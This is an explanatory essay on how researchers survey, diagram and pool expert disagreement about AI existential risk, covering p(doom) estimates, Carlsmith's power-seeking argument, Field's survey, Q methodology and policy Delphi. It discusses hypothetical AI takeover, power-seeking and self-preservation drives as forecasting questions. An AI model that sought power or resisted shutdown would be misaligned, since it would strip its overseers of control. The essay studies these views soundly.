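# Mapping Disagreement Among AI Safety Researchers: Methods and Evidence

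## Why map a disagreement instead of averaging it

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers in the field worry most about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field often sum up their worry in a single percentage called p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

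Guesses about the chance of AI doom vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It also includes a remark from Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Even among 59 leaders of the field surveyed in February 2026, answers ran from 5% to 95%. The numbers reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, while a top Pentagon official rejected the warning.

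Many AI safety researchers know one another's arguments well and still disagree. Several groups have tried to find out why, using surveys, argument diagrams, structured conversations and joint forecasting projects. It is harder to establish whether these exercises change anyone's beliefs or only describe them better.

### What the researchers disagree about

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more divided than outsiders might expect. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the counts below are minimums.

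Some of the disagreement is about when very capable AI will arrive, and how suddenly. Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble improved versions of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Four thought a "hard takeoff" likely and one thought it unlikely. In a hard takeoff, progress becomes extremely fast once AI can do AI research, and superintelligence follows within months, days or even hours.

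They also disagreed about whether such systems will have dangerous goals. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) takes over the world, and two rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, pointed out that AI systems had not turned out to be genies that take every request too literally, and thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to.

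How society will respond is also unknown. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% but the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions.

These views lead to different advice about which work helps. Belrose favoured open-source AI because it spreads power, while another respondent saw the misuse of open-source models as an existential threat. Six respondents named mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, as one of the most promising lines of research, and two spoke against it. Seven wanted regulation and two were unenthusiastic. When asked for a probability of catastrophe, many complained that the question was unhelpful.

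### Two people at 20%

For example, suppose catastrophe requires that advanced AI seeks power over humans and that society then fails to contain it. Researcher A thinks power-seeking is very likely but trusts society to contain it, while Researcher B thinks power-seeking is unlikely but has little faith that society would contain it. Each multiplies the probabilities of the two steps to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

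| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| AI seeks power | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Society fails to contain it, if AI seeks power | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| The same, if power-seeking becomes certain | 25% | 80% |
| The same, if failure to contain becomes certain | 80% | 25% |

Averaging the two totals gives 20% and makes the researchers appear to agree completely. If an experiment then showed beyond doubt that advanced AI seeks power, A would move to 25% and B to 80%. The average would jump to 52.5%, which nobody could have predicted from the original 20%. Averaging each step before multiplying does not help either, because it gives 0.525 × 0.525, or about 28%, a figure that neither researcher holds.

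Real estimates can differ in the same way. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises: (1) powerful, agentic AI becomes feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned systems prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. His probabilities for the six multiply to about 5%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts about world events, worked through the same premises and arrived at 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The relative gap was widest on the disempowerment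 premise, which they put at 5% and Carlsmith at 40%.

"Doom" also has no fixed meaning. Some people use it for literal extinction, others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each of these outcomes could have its own probability and its own points of dispute. Two people's numbers alone therefore don't show whether they have the same future in mind.

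Even when everyone is asked about the same outcome, a single probability combines how much evidence someone has with which way it points. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes splitting each answer into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C / (C + N). A sceptic with C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%, while a worried expert with C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998 has a probability of 25%. The second figure is 250 times the first, yet both people see the same strength of evidence for catastrophe. They differ over the evidence against it and over how much they think they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, not a finding about real experts, but probabilities alone can't rule it out.

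### Cruxes, hidden assumptions and worldview clusters

A crux is a claim that, if a person changed their mind about it, would also change their mind, or their probability, on the main question. Almost any fact shifts a probability slightly, so *Training Regime Day 9 Double Crux* reserves the word for claims that would change a view substantially. "Advanced AI will seek power" is a large crux for B, whose estimate would rise by 60 points if the claim were proved. Proof would add only 5 points to A's estimate, though disproof would take it to zero.

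A double crux is a crux that two people share and disagree about. *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because they disagree about whether there are crocodiles in it. Instead of arguing about safety, they can check for crocodiles. Power-seeking is also a double crux for A and B, although someone who had seen only their totals would have no reason to bring them together to discuss it.

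A hidden assumption is a premise that someone's conclusion depends on but that they have not stated. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) claims to have found one beneath Carlsmith's premises. Many writers argue for the risk of catastrophe by appealing to instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that many different agents will pursue power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that power would help many agents reach their goals. The second is that many agents are therefore likely to pursue power. The third is that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would also help most people reach many goals, but most don't rob banks, because they have other values that count against it. According to Thorstad, the argument for catastrophe needs the third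 claim, which is the strongest, but its defenders mostly argue for the first two.

A defender might answer that Carlsmith's premise covers only *some* misaligned systems, so a few very ambitious ones would be enough. That reply has some force. It also illustrates a general problem with hidden assumptions, which is that an opponent usually supplies them and the person said to hold them may disagree.

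A worldview cluster is a group of people who answer many questions in similar ways, so that one answer helps predict the others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and described two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. This correlation does not show which belief supports the other, or whether both come from something else, such as a person's training. Finding two clusters also does not mean there are only two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presents the wider public debate as a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than a clash between two sides.

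### What averages and consensus are good for

Summaries are still useful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that p(doom) has become a question for lawmakers and investors. They cannot work through seventeen interviews before each decision, so a sentence that most experts can accept is very useful to them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report provided one when it judged, according to Axios' summary, that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Despite the criticism of single probabilities, Lohn still advises policymakers to ask for them, and to ask as well how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

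Averages also have arithmetic on their side. Suppose two forecasters guess what share of AI models will fail some test next year. One says 8%, the other 20%, and the true share turns out to be 10%. Their errors are 2 and 10 points, and the average of the squared errors is 52. Their mean guess, 14%, is wrong by 4 points, which squared is 16. The difference of 36 is exactly the variance of the two guesses, and this is no accident:

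squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Since variance is never negative, the average estimate's error by this measure is never larger than the members' average error. It can be larger than the best member's error, as it is here. Averaging also helps little when everyone errs in the same direction, which is a real risk among people who have read the same papers.

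How to pool estimates depends on the evidence and reasoning behind them. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, gives a combined degree of belief of 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither adds any against. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same rule gives 4.2%. For experts who have judged the same evidence differently, which is closer to the situation in AI safety, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average. Telling these cases apart requires more information than the two percentages.

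Pooling can preserve some of a disagreement's structure if the questions contain it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, forecasters answered many questions within specific scenarios of AI progress so the institute could partly identify how much risk rapid progress adds. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another does or does not happen. One conditional question, about catastrophe given that AI seeks power, would have separated A from B.

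In consensus methods, group members try to agree on a text or move towards one another's answers. These methods work well when people must act together and can support the same measure for different reasons. But A and B could sign a statement that the risk is about 20% without discovering that they disagree about both steps of the argument.

### Three tests for a method

Mapping has its own ways to fail. Three questions help to judge any attempt at it:

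1. Does the method reveal structure that nobody had already described?
2. Do the participants recognise their own views in the result?
3. Did anyone measure belief change, by comparing the same people's answers before and after?

A map that only sorts researchers into the worried and the unworried adds nothing new, because their overall risk estimates already do that. It needs to show something those estimates don't, such as the step in the argument where two researchers start to disagree, or the evidence that would change one's mind but not the other's.

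People may not recognize their own view in a map, because whoever draws it chooses its structure. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's list of things that must go wrong may push everyone's estimates down. With five steps at 0.8 each, the probability of catastrophe is about 33% if all five must go wrong for it to happen, but about 67% if all five must go right for humanity to be safe. Lifland thought the second structure, in which people have to reach a state of safety, was closer to the truth. Someone who agrees will not find their view in the first kind of diagram, whatever numbers they enter. The same caution applies to A and B's two steps, and to the online tree Herrington presents in *We made a map of the doom debate*, where users set their own probabilities on branches that the project team drew. Even when people do recognize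 their view, the map may be wrong, because people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

Measuring belief change, in the strict sense, requires recording people's beliefs before and after. Participants who say afterwards that a conversation changed their minds are relying on memory. Field had experts rate nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. It provided a baseline, which matters because people's answers can change simply from being asked the same questions twice.

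A change of mind is not a success in itself. Suppose the two forecasters who guessed 8% and 20% meet, feel awkward about the gap, and both settle on 14%. Their average is exactly as wrong as before, the better forecaster is now further from the truth, and their forecasts no longer show that they disagreed. People also change their minds because they defer to seniority or lose an argument to someone quicker who is wrong. Conversely, A and B might talk for a day without changing any of their numbers, but learn which experiment would move them to 25% and 80%. Nobody can check a forecast of existential catastrophe in time to learn from it, so evidence that a change went in the right direction has to come from questions that resolve sooner.

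## Surveys that look for distinct worldviews

Researchers can look for structure in a disagreement by asking many people the same questions and checking which answers go together. Field found the "tool" and "agent" worldviews this way. Field started with 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections, then reworded the top nine as statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

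Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Roughly 66% worked in academic research, 16% in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Two of the nine statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

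| Statement (shortened) | Agree, all groups | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
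| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

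In this sample, safety researchers differed most from the other two groups over whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. They were also more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI. All three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives.

These averages come from very few safety researchers. Their 9% share of the sample suggests about ten people, but every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The gap over "overstated" is wide enough to be credible even with so few responses, but their small differences from the other groups on self-preservation and wasted time could easily be chance.

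Field found the two worldviews by checking which ratings rose and fell together across respondents. Field linked two statements when their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 (1 means the ratings move in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship). The tool view consisted of three linked beliefs: that future AIs will lack goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The agent view consisted of the belief in self-preservation drives and the belief that technical researchers should be concerned. Views about control were also related to views about timing. People who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among people who never wanted AGI.

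Respondents with the tool view also tended to know fewer AI safety terms. Field asked about "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people who knew this term well or fairly well thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. In the abstract, Field mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

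Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. That may be right, but worry could just as well lead people to read the research. Safety researchers, who are worried and know the terms because of their jobs, would produce some of the correlation by themselves. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The 15% who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were only three or four people. Familiarity also cannot explain why people who all know the literature still disagree.

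### Two camps or two ends of a scale

Field's method grouped statements and did not sort people. Suppose AI experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried. Their ratings of the tool statements would still rise and fall together, and in the opposite direction to their ratings of the agent statements. The correlations would look like two worldviews even though the experts had not split into two camps. Field also picked the five statements in the network because they had the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look neater than it would with all nine.

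Some respondents combined the two views. In the table, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a tool belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an agent belief. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

The statements also limited what Field could find. They began as objections from AI experts who had just heard the case for existential risk, so they separate sceptics from worried people well but have little to do with the disputes inside AI safety over open-source models or mechanistic interpretability. Even with better statements, seven people would be too few to reveal clusters among safety researchers.

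### Five minutes of reading

Between their two rounds of ratings, respondents had up to five minutes to read a randomly assigned text. Three of the four texts were warnings. One, by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* dealt mainly with technologies other than AI. An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth text, a WIRED article, was the baseline.

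Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. After the reading, agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. People who read the news article reacted much like people who read Aschenbrenner's text.

In Field's interpretation, the lack of movement supports the existence of robust worldviews, whose holders may be defensive or find it hard to update. The small sample explains it equally well. Only 87 respondents got past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With two groups of 22, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about 0.85 standard deviations:

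2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.85

For the statement that risks are overstated, this is a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be somewhat more sensitive, but the experiment could still have missed a shift of a third of a point. The 24 people who dropped out may also have been the ones who liked their text least. Field did not check whether opinions changed later, and five minutes of reading is a much weaker intervention than a long argument with an opponent. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely but leaves most other possibilities open.

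### The 2026 Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers that attendees allowed the organisers to publish ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

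Attendees interpreted the question in different ways. It did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. Some of the spread in estimates therefore comes from different readings of "disempowerment".

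Attendees also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, as one might expect if an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. But the correlation was only −0.25, which means timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the correlation squared). With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.48 and zero. The organisers called the relationship weak. In Field's network, correlations of this size count as links within a worldview, so some of the beliefs in each worldview may be only loosely related.

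Timelines made more difference to what people wanted to fund. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), attendees gave an average of −0.14 to resources for work against takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Two people with the same risk estimate might therefore disagree about whether to increase or cut funding because they expect AGI at different times. Attendees agreed more about preventing AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 wanting more resources for it.

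One critic doubted that all attendees had understood the funding question the same way. Some may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have divided a fixed budget and had to give something a negative score. If people with early timelines read the question differently from people with late timelines, that could explain some of the split.

The memos that attendees wrote for the meeting explain more of their reasoning. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely fixed the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Others thought that current models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. Some also considered relying on AI systems to do alignment research a workable strategy, while others asked what distinguishes it from a plan to "build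 a superintelligence and hope for the best". Either dispute could be a crux, but the organisers summarised the memos separately from the survey answers, so readers can't tell from the summary whether people who think alignment is going well gave lower risk estimates.

### Who gets asked

The Summit survey drew an objection that applies to most surveys of experts. One critic argued that the invitations favoured a single cluster of ideas, associated with effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. According to the critic, the organisers then recommended memos by central members of that cluster, polled the attendees, and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic thought the invitees represented maybe 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

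The organisers conceded that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, and that some of the talks and popular memos had stressed takeover by humans, the risk on which the survey found most agreement. But they thought the effect was smaller than the critic supposed, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. This reply addresses the influence of the memos and agenda better than it addresses the selection of attendees.

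A second commenter listed five clusters that care about existential risk but do not fit the Constellation description:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation;
- people around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI;
- academic machine-learning researchers;
- people who study safety as a problem of many interacting agents and of society and politics;
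- people around Anthropic, whom the commenter saw as more favourable to racing ahead.

An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented at the Summit. The second commenter cared less about head counts and suggested asking whether the strongest critics of the consensus from each cluster were invited. The commenter guessed that the Summit would score in the middle by that measure.

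All of these are impressions, and nobody has tested whether the five clusters would appear in data. Insiders can misjudge their own field. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly believed that their community did.

Missing groups can distort small samples badly. McLean approached several people at MIRI for the 17 interviews, but none was available. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, and the project had little chance to include a reply. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) had a similar problem with a panel of 14 researchers and a larger open poll. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, both groups rated, on a scale from −5 to +5, whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risk.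 The panel averaged +1.2 and the wider community −1.2. A different choice of panellists could have reversed the panel's answer. A commenter pointed out that about half the panel specialised in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML agreed that the criticism was fair.

The wording of a survey also affects who answers. AI Impacts, a research group, polled AI researchers in 2023 on the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of them gave 5% or more. The median at the Summit was 25%, but that question was not limited to AI. Even the lower figure may come from a sample that was more worried than the field as a whole. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer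 because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey underrepresents their views.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. The team asked a more open question, which was what one thing most worried respondents about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while about 3% named existential risk. These figures are compatible with Field's 77%, because someone can think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and still worry more about malicious use. Selection is a problem here too, since only 7.6% of the people contacted responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that interest in the questions affected who did.

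Even well-chosen respondents can interpret the same question differently without knowing it. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, the public split into two opposing camps. People who agreed mostly seemed to mean neglect relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared the community with ordinary opinion. One reader commented on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. A clustering method would put such people in opposing groups even if they held the same view.

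### Sorting statements instead of rating them

Better statistics can test whether distinct worldviews exist within a biased sample, though they cannot correct the bias. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between responses to all the statements and estimates the smallest number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that can reproduce them. With Field's data, it could help show whether a single scale from relaxed to worried is enough to explain those correlations.

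In latent profile analysis, an analyst assumes that the sample mixes several hidden groups of people, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The analyst then compares versions with different numbers of groups. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard used this method on 2,352 AI scientists in a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. The largest group, 41%, was ambivalent and saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive, nearly 10% were sceptical and almost nobody was indifferent. A survey with questions only about risk could not have separated the ambivalent group from people who see high risks and few benefits.

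Q methodology, which comes from psychology, groups people by comparing their whole patterns of priorities. *Using Q Methodology to Investigate Subjective Views and Beliefs in Design, Technology* divides it into seven stages. The researcher collects the range of opinions on a topic, reduces them to a set of statements and chooses participants. Each participant sorts the statements on a grid and then explains the choices in an interview. Finally, the researcher runs a factor analysis that compares people instead of statements, and interprets the groups.

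The grid has a fixed number of places at each level, usually with few at the extremes and many in the middle. A respondent to Field's survey could strongly agree with all nine statements, but a Q sort forces people to make trade-offs between statements, as SJSU iSchool's *Q Methodology* (2026) explains. Suppose Researchers A and B, who both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and a third researcher, C, each sort five statements. To keep the arithmetic short, their grid has one place at each level.

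| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will seek power | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Society would contain a misbehaving AI | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| People who misuse AI are the greater danger | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Current safety tests are informative | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| AI development should slow down | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Everyone uses the same five numbers, which average zero and whose squares add up to 10, so the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. The correlation is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.8 for A and C, (−4 − 1 − 2 + 0 + 0)/10 = −0.7 for A and B, and −0.8 for B and C. A and C share a viewpoint, and B holds roughly the opposite one.

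A factor analysis would place these three people on one factor, with A and C at one end and B at the other. If B's sort were nearly uncorrelated with the other two, B would need a second factor, which would indicate a separate worldview. Q methodology can help show whether people hold different worldviews or opposite positions on one scale, which cannot be determined from Field's correlations.

A Q study needs few participants. In one abstract for the September meeting of the Q Conference (2026), 31 graduate students sorted 20 statements about AI in their coursework. The analysis found three viewpoints: sceptics concerned about critical thinking, enthusiasts who valued efficiency, and pragmatists who used AI for organising and feedback. These viewpoints explained 48% of the variation between sorts. Other abstracts cover the views of school administrators and news audiences on AI. None of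 the 55 titles is about AI safety researchers, and there appears to be no published Q study of them.

Such a study would suit a small field whose members often dispute the wording of questions, because they could raise their objections in the interviews and also say whether any of the resulting viewpoints matches their own. The researcher would still choose the statements and decide how many factors to keep, and a sample of 30 hand-picked people couldn't show how common each viewpoint is. But a handful of participants from each of the commenter's five clusters would be enough for a first test of those clusters. If people from MIRI and Anthropic sorted the statements in much the same way, the list of clusters would need to be revised.

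## Policy Delphi: the study of European AI governance

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire privately, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers without names, and the experts answer again. Unlike respondents in an ordinary survey, they can learn what the others think and why. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists four components of the method: anonymity, repeated rounds, a statistical summary (usually a mean or median) and controlled feedback. The feedback can consist of individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments.

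Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The organisers report the median, 10%. The expert who answered 60% can then lower that estimate, or keep it and explain what the others have missed. In the typical version of Delphi that Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) describe in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, the rounds may continue until the answers hardly change. The organisers then combine the last answers into a single group judgement.

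A single group answer makes sense for a forecast that will turn out right or wrong, but it would hide the dispute over a question such as whether governments should license AI developers. In 1970 the American systems analyst Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for such disputed questions. It uses the same anonymous rounds as a standard Delphi to bring out the range of positions and the reasons for them.

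### Turoff's six steps

Turoff explained the method in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). A policy Delphi usually has ten to fifty respondents and leaves the decision to someone else, often a small committee. A question about AI can illustrate its six steps:

1. State the issues. The organisers decide what is in dispute and how to word it. One issue might be whether governments should control the training of very large AI models.
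2. List the options. These might include licences, a temporary ban and voluntary standards, and respondents can add their own.
3. Collect first positions. Respondents rate each option, so the organisers can see which ones everybody accepts, which ones hardly matter and which ones divide the group.
4. Explore the reasons for disagreement. Respondents give the facts, views and assumptions behind their ratings.
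5. Evaluate those reasons. Everyone rates the arguments, including arguments against their own position.
6. Reconsider the options. Respondents rate the options again in the light of the arguments and of how the group judged them.

In the fourth step, people can state their own hidden assumptions, so an opponent doesn't have to guess them. Turoff also recommended statements of the form "if A then B", which are similar to the conditional forecasts that a later adversarial collaboration on AI risk used to find cruxes.

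All six steps would take five rounds, but most organisers manage with three or four by writing out the obvious issues and options in advance and asking for reasons in the first round. The work is still heavy because respondents with strong views write a lot. Turoff estimated that the material grows five to ten times by the second round. A 1970 study of American civil defence policy began with about seventy items, and its respondents generated roughly eight times as much. They circled "could" or "could not" and "should" or "should not" in the wording of some items, then wrote the strongest arguments they could for the various sides.

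Turoff thought the third round especially valuable for people with strong views. In the first two rounds, they tend to assume that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct the misunderstanding. When the third questionnaire arrives, they realise that the other side also believes it has valid points, and they begin to argue more carefully. Some groups move from disagreement to agreement, and others discover that an issue they had agreed on is harder than it looked. Turoff bases these observations on experience, without before-and-after measurements.

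### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

Turoff recommended four separate ratings, two for the options and two for the arguments.

| Rating | What respondents rate | Highest level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Clear benefits, little or no harm | Major harm |
| Feasibility | Options | No technical or political obstacles | Unworkable |
| Importance | Arguments | Bears directly on the main issue | No relevance |
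| Confidence | Arguments | Low risk of being wrong | Great risk of being wrong |

Each scale has four levels and no neutral midpoint, though respondents can always decline to judge. Turoff left out the midpoint because he thought neutral answers gave little information and because he wanted people to think an issue through.

Suppose D rates licences for training the largest AI models very desirable and E rates them very undesirable. D's main argument is that safety tests miss dangerous abilities. If both consider this argument very important, but D is certain of it and E finds it unreliable, they disagree about a fact. Research on how well the tests work could bring them closer, and the claim may be a double crux. But if both are certain that the tests miss dangerous abilities and only D thinks this important, the same research will not help. E may believe that scientists should not need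 a government's permission even for risky research.

The other two ratings separate disputes over aims from disputes over means. Two people who both want licences may disagree about whether any government could enforce them. Asking only whether they support licences would mix the two judgements.

The ratings do not completely separate facts from values. On Turoff's scale, a very desirable option "will have a positive effect and little or no negative effect", which is partly a prediction. Two people with the same values can give different desirability ratings because they expect different consequences. Someone may also rate an argument as important, despite thinking it false, because other people believe it. The organisers therefore need the written reasons to interpret the ratings.

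Some disagreements also come from competing interests. The planning researcher Jerry Schneider proposed checking for this by adding up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. If academics, officials and company staff average 1.5, 2.0 and 3.5 on an item, the sum is 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.0. If they average 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the sum is 0.4. A high sum means that opinions vary with affiliation, though the groups could differ in what they know as well as in what they stand to gain.

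### The European panel

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study the European Union's regulation of AI. To their knowledge, it was the first policy Delphi on AI governance itself. They wanted to know what experts disagreed about and whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, could remain useful as the technology changed.

In April 2024 the team invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which opened three weeks after the first closed. Only 12 people answered both, so there were 29 respondents in all. The first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. The second round had only one industry respondent, who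 had not taken part in the first.

The participants were governance experts, and their disputes differ from those among AI safety researchers. When asked to select up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, 12 of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Several wrote that they worried more about near-term and medium-term harm to society than about existential risk.

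On most questions, the experts chose a level from 1 to 5 and could explain their choice in a text box. The team measured consensus by the largest share of answers that fell on any two neighbouring levels. A share above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low.

With so few people, a single answer can change a consensus label. Eighteen of the 22 experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. This share, about 82%, counts as high consensus, but one different answer would have reduced it to medium. The rule can also count people who have not taken a side as part of a consensus. For the statement that governments will severely restrict larger and more capable models because of safety concerns, the team reported high consensus on "neutral to unlikely". Half of the experts in that consensus thought restrictions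 unlikely, and the other half chose the neutral level, which could mean "about fifty-fifty" or "I have no idea". On Turoff's scales, those who chose neutral would have had to lean one way or decline to judge.

The panel agreed clearly on some points. About 84% considered it important for the future of the AI Act that regulators have enough resources to enforce it. 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, although a panel with more people from industry might have answered differently. Only 61% considered a technology-neutral definition of AI important for the Act's future, although the EU usually regards such a definition as a way to keep a law from going out of date.

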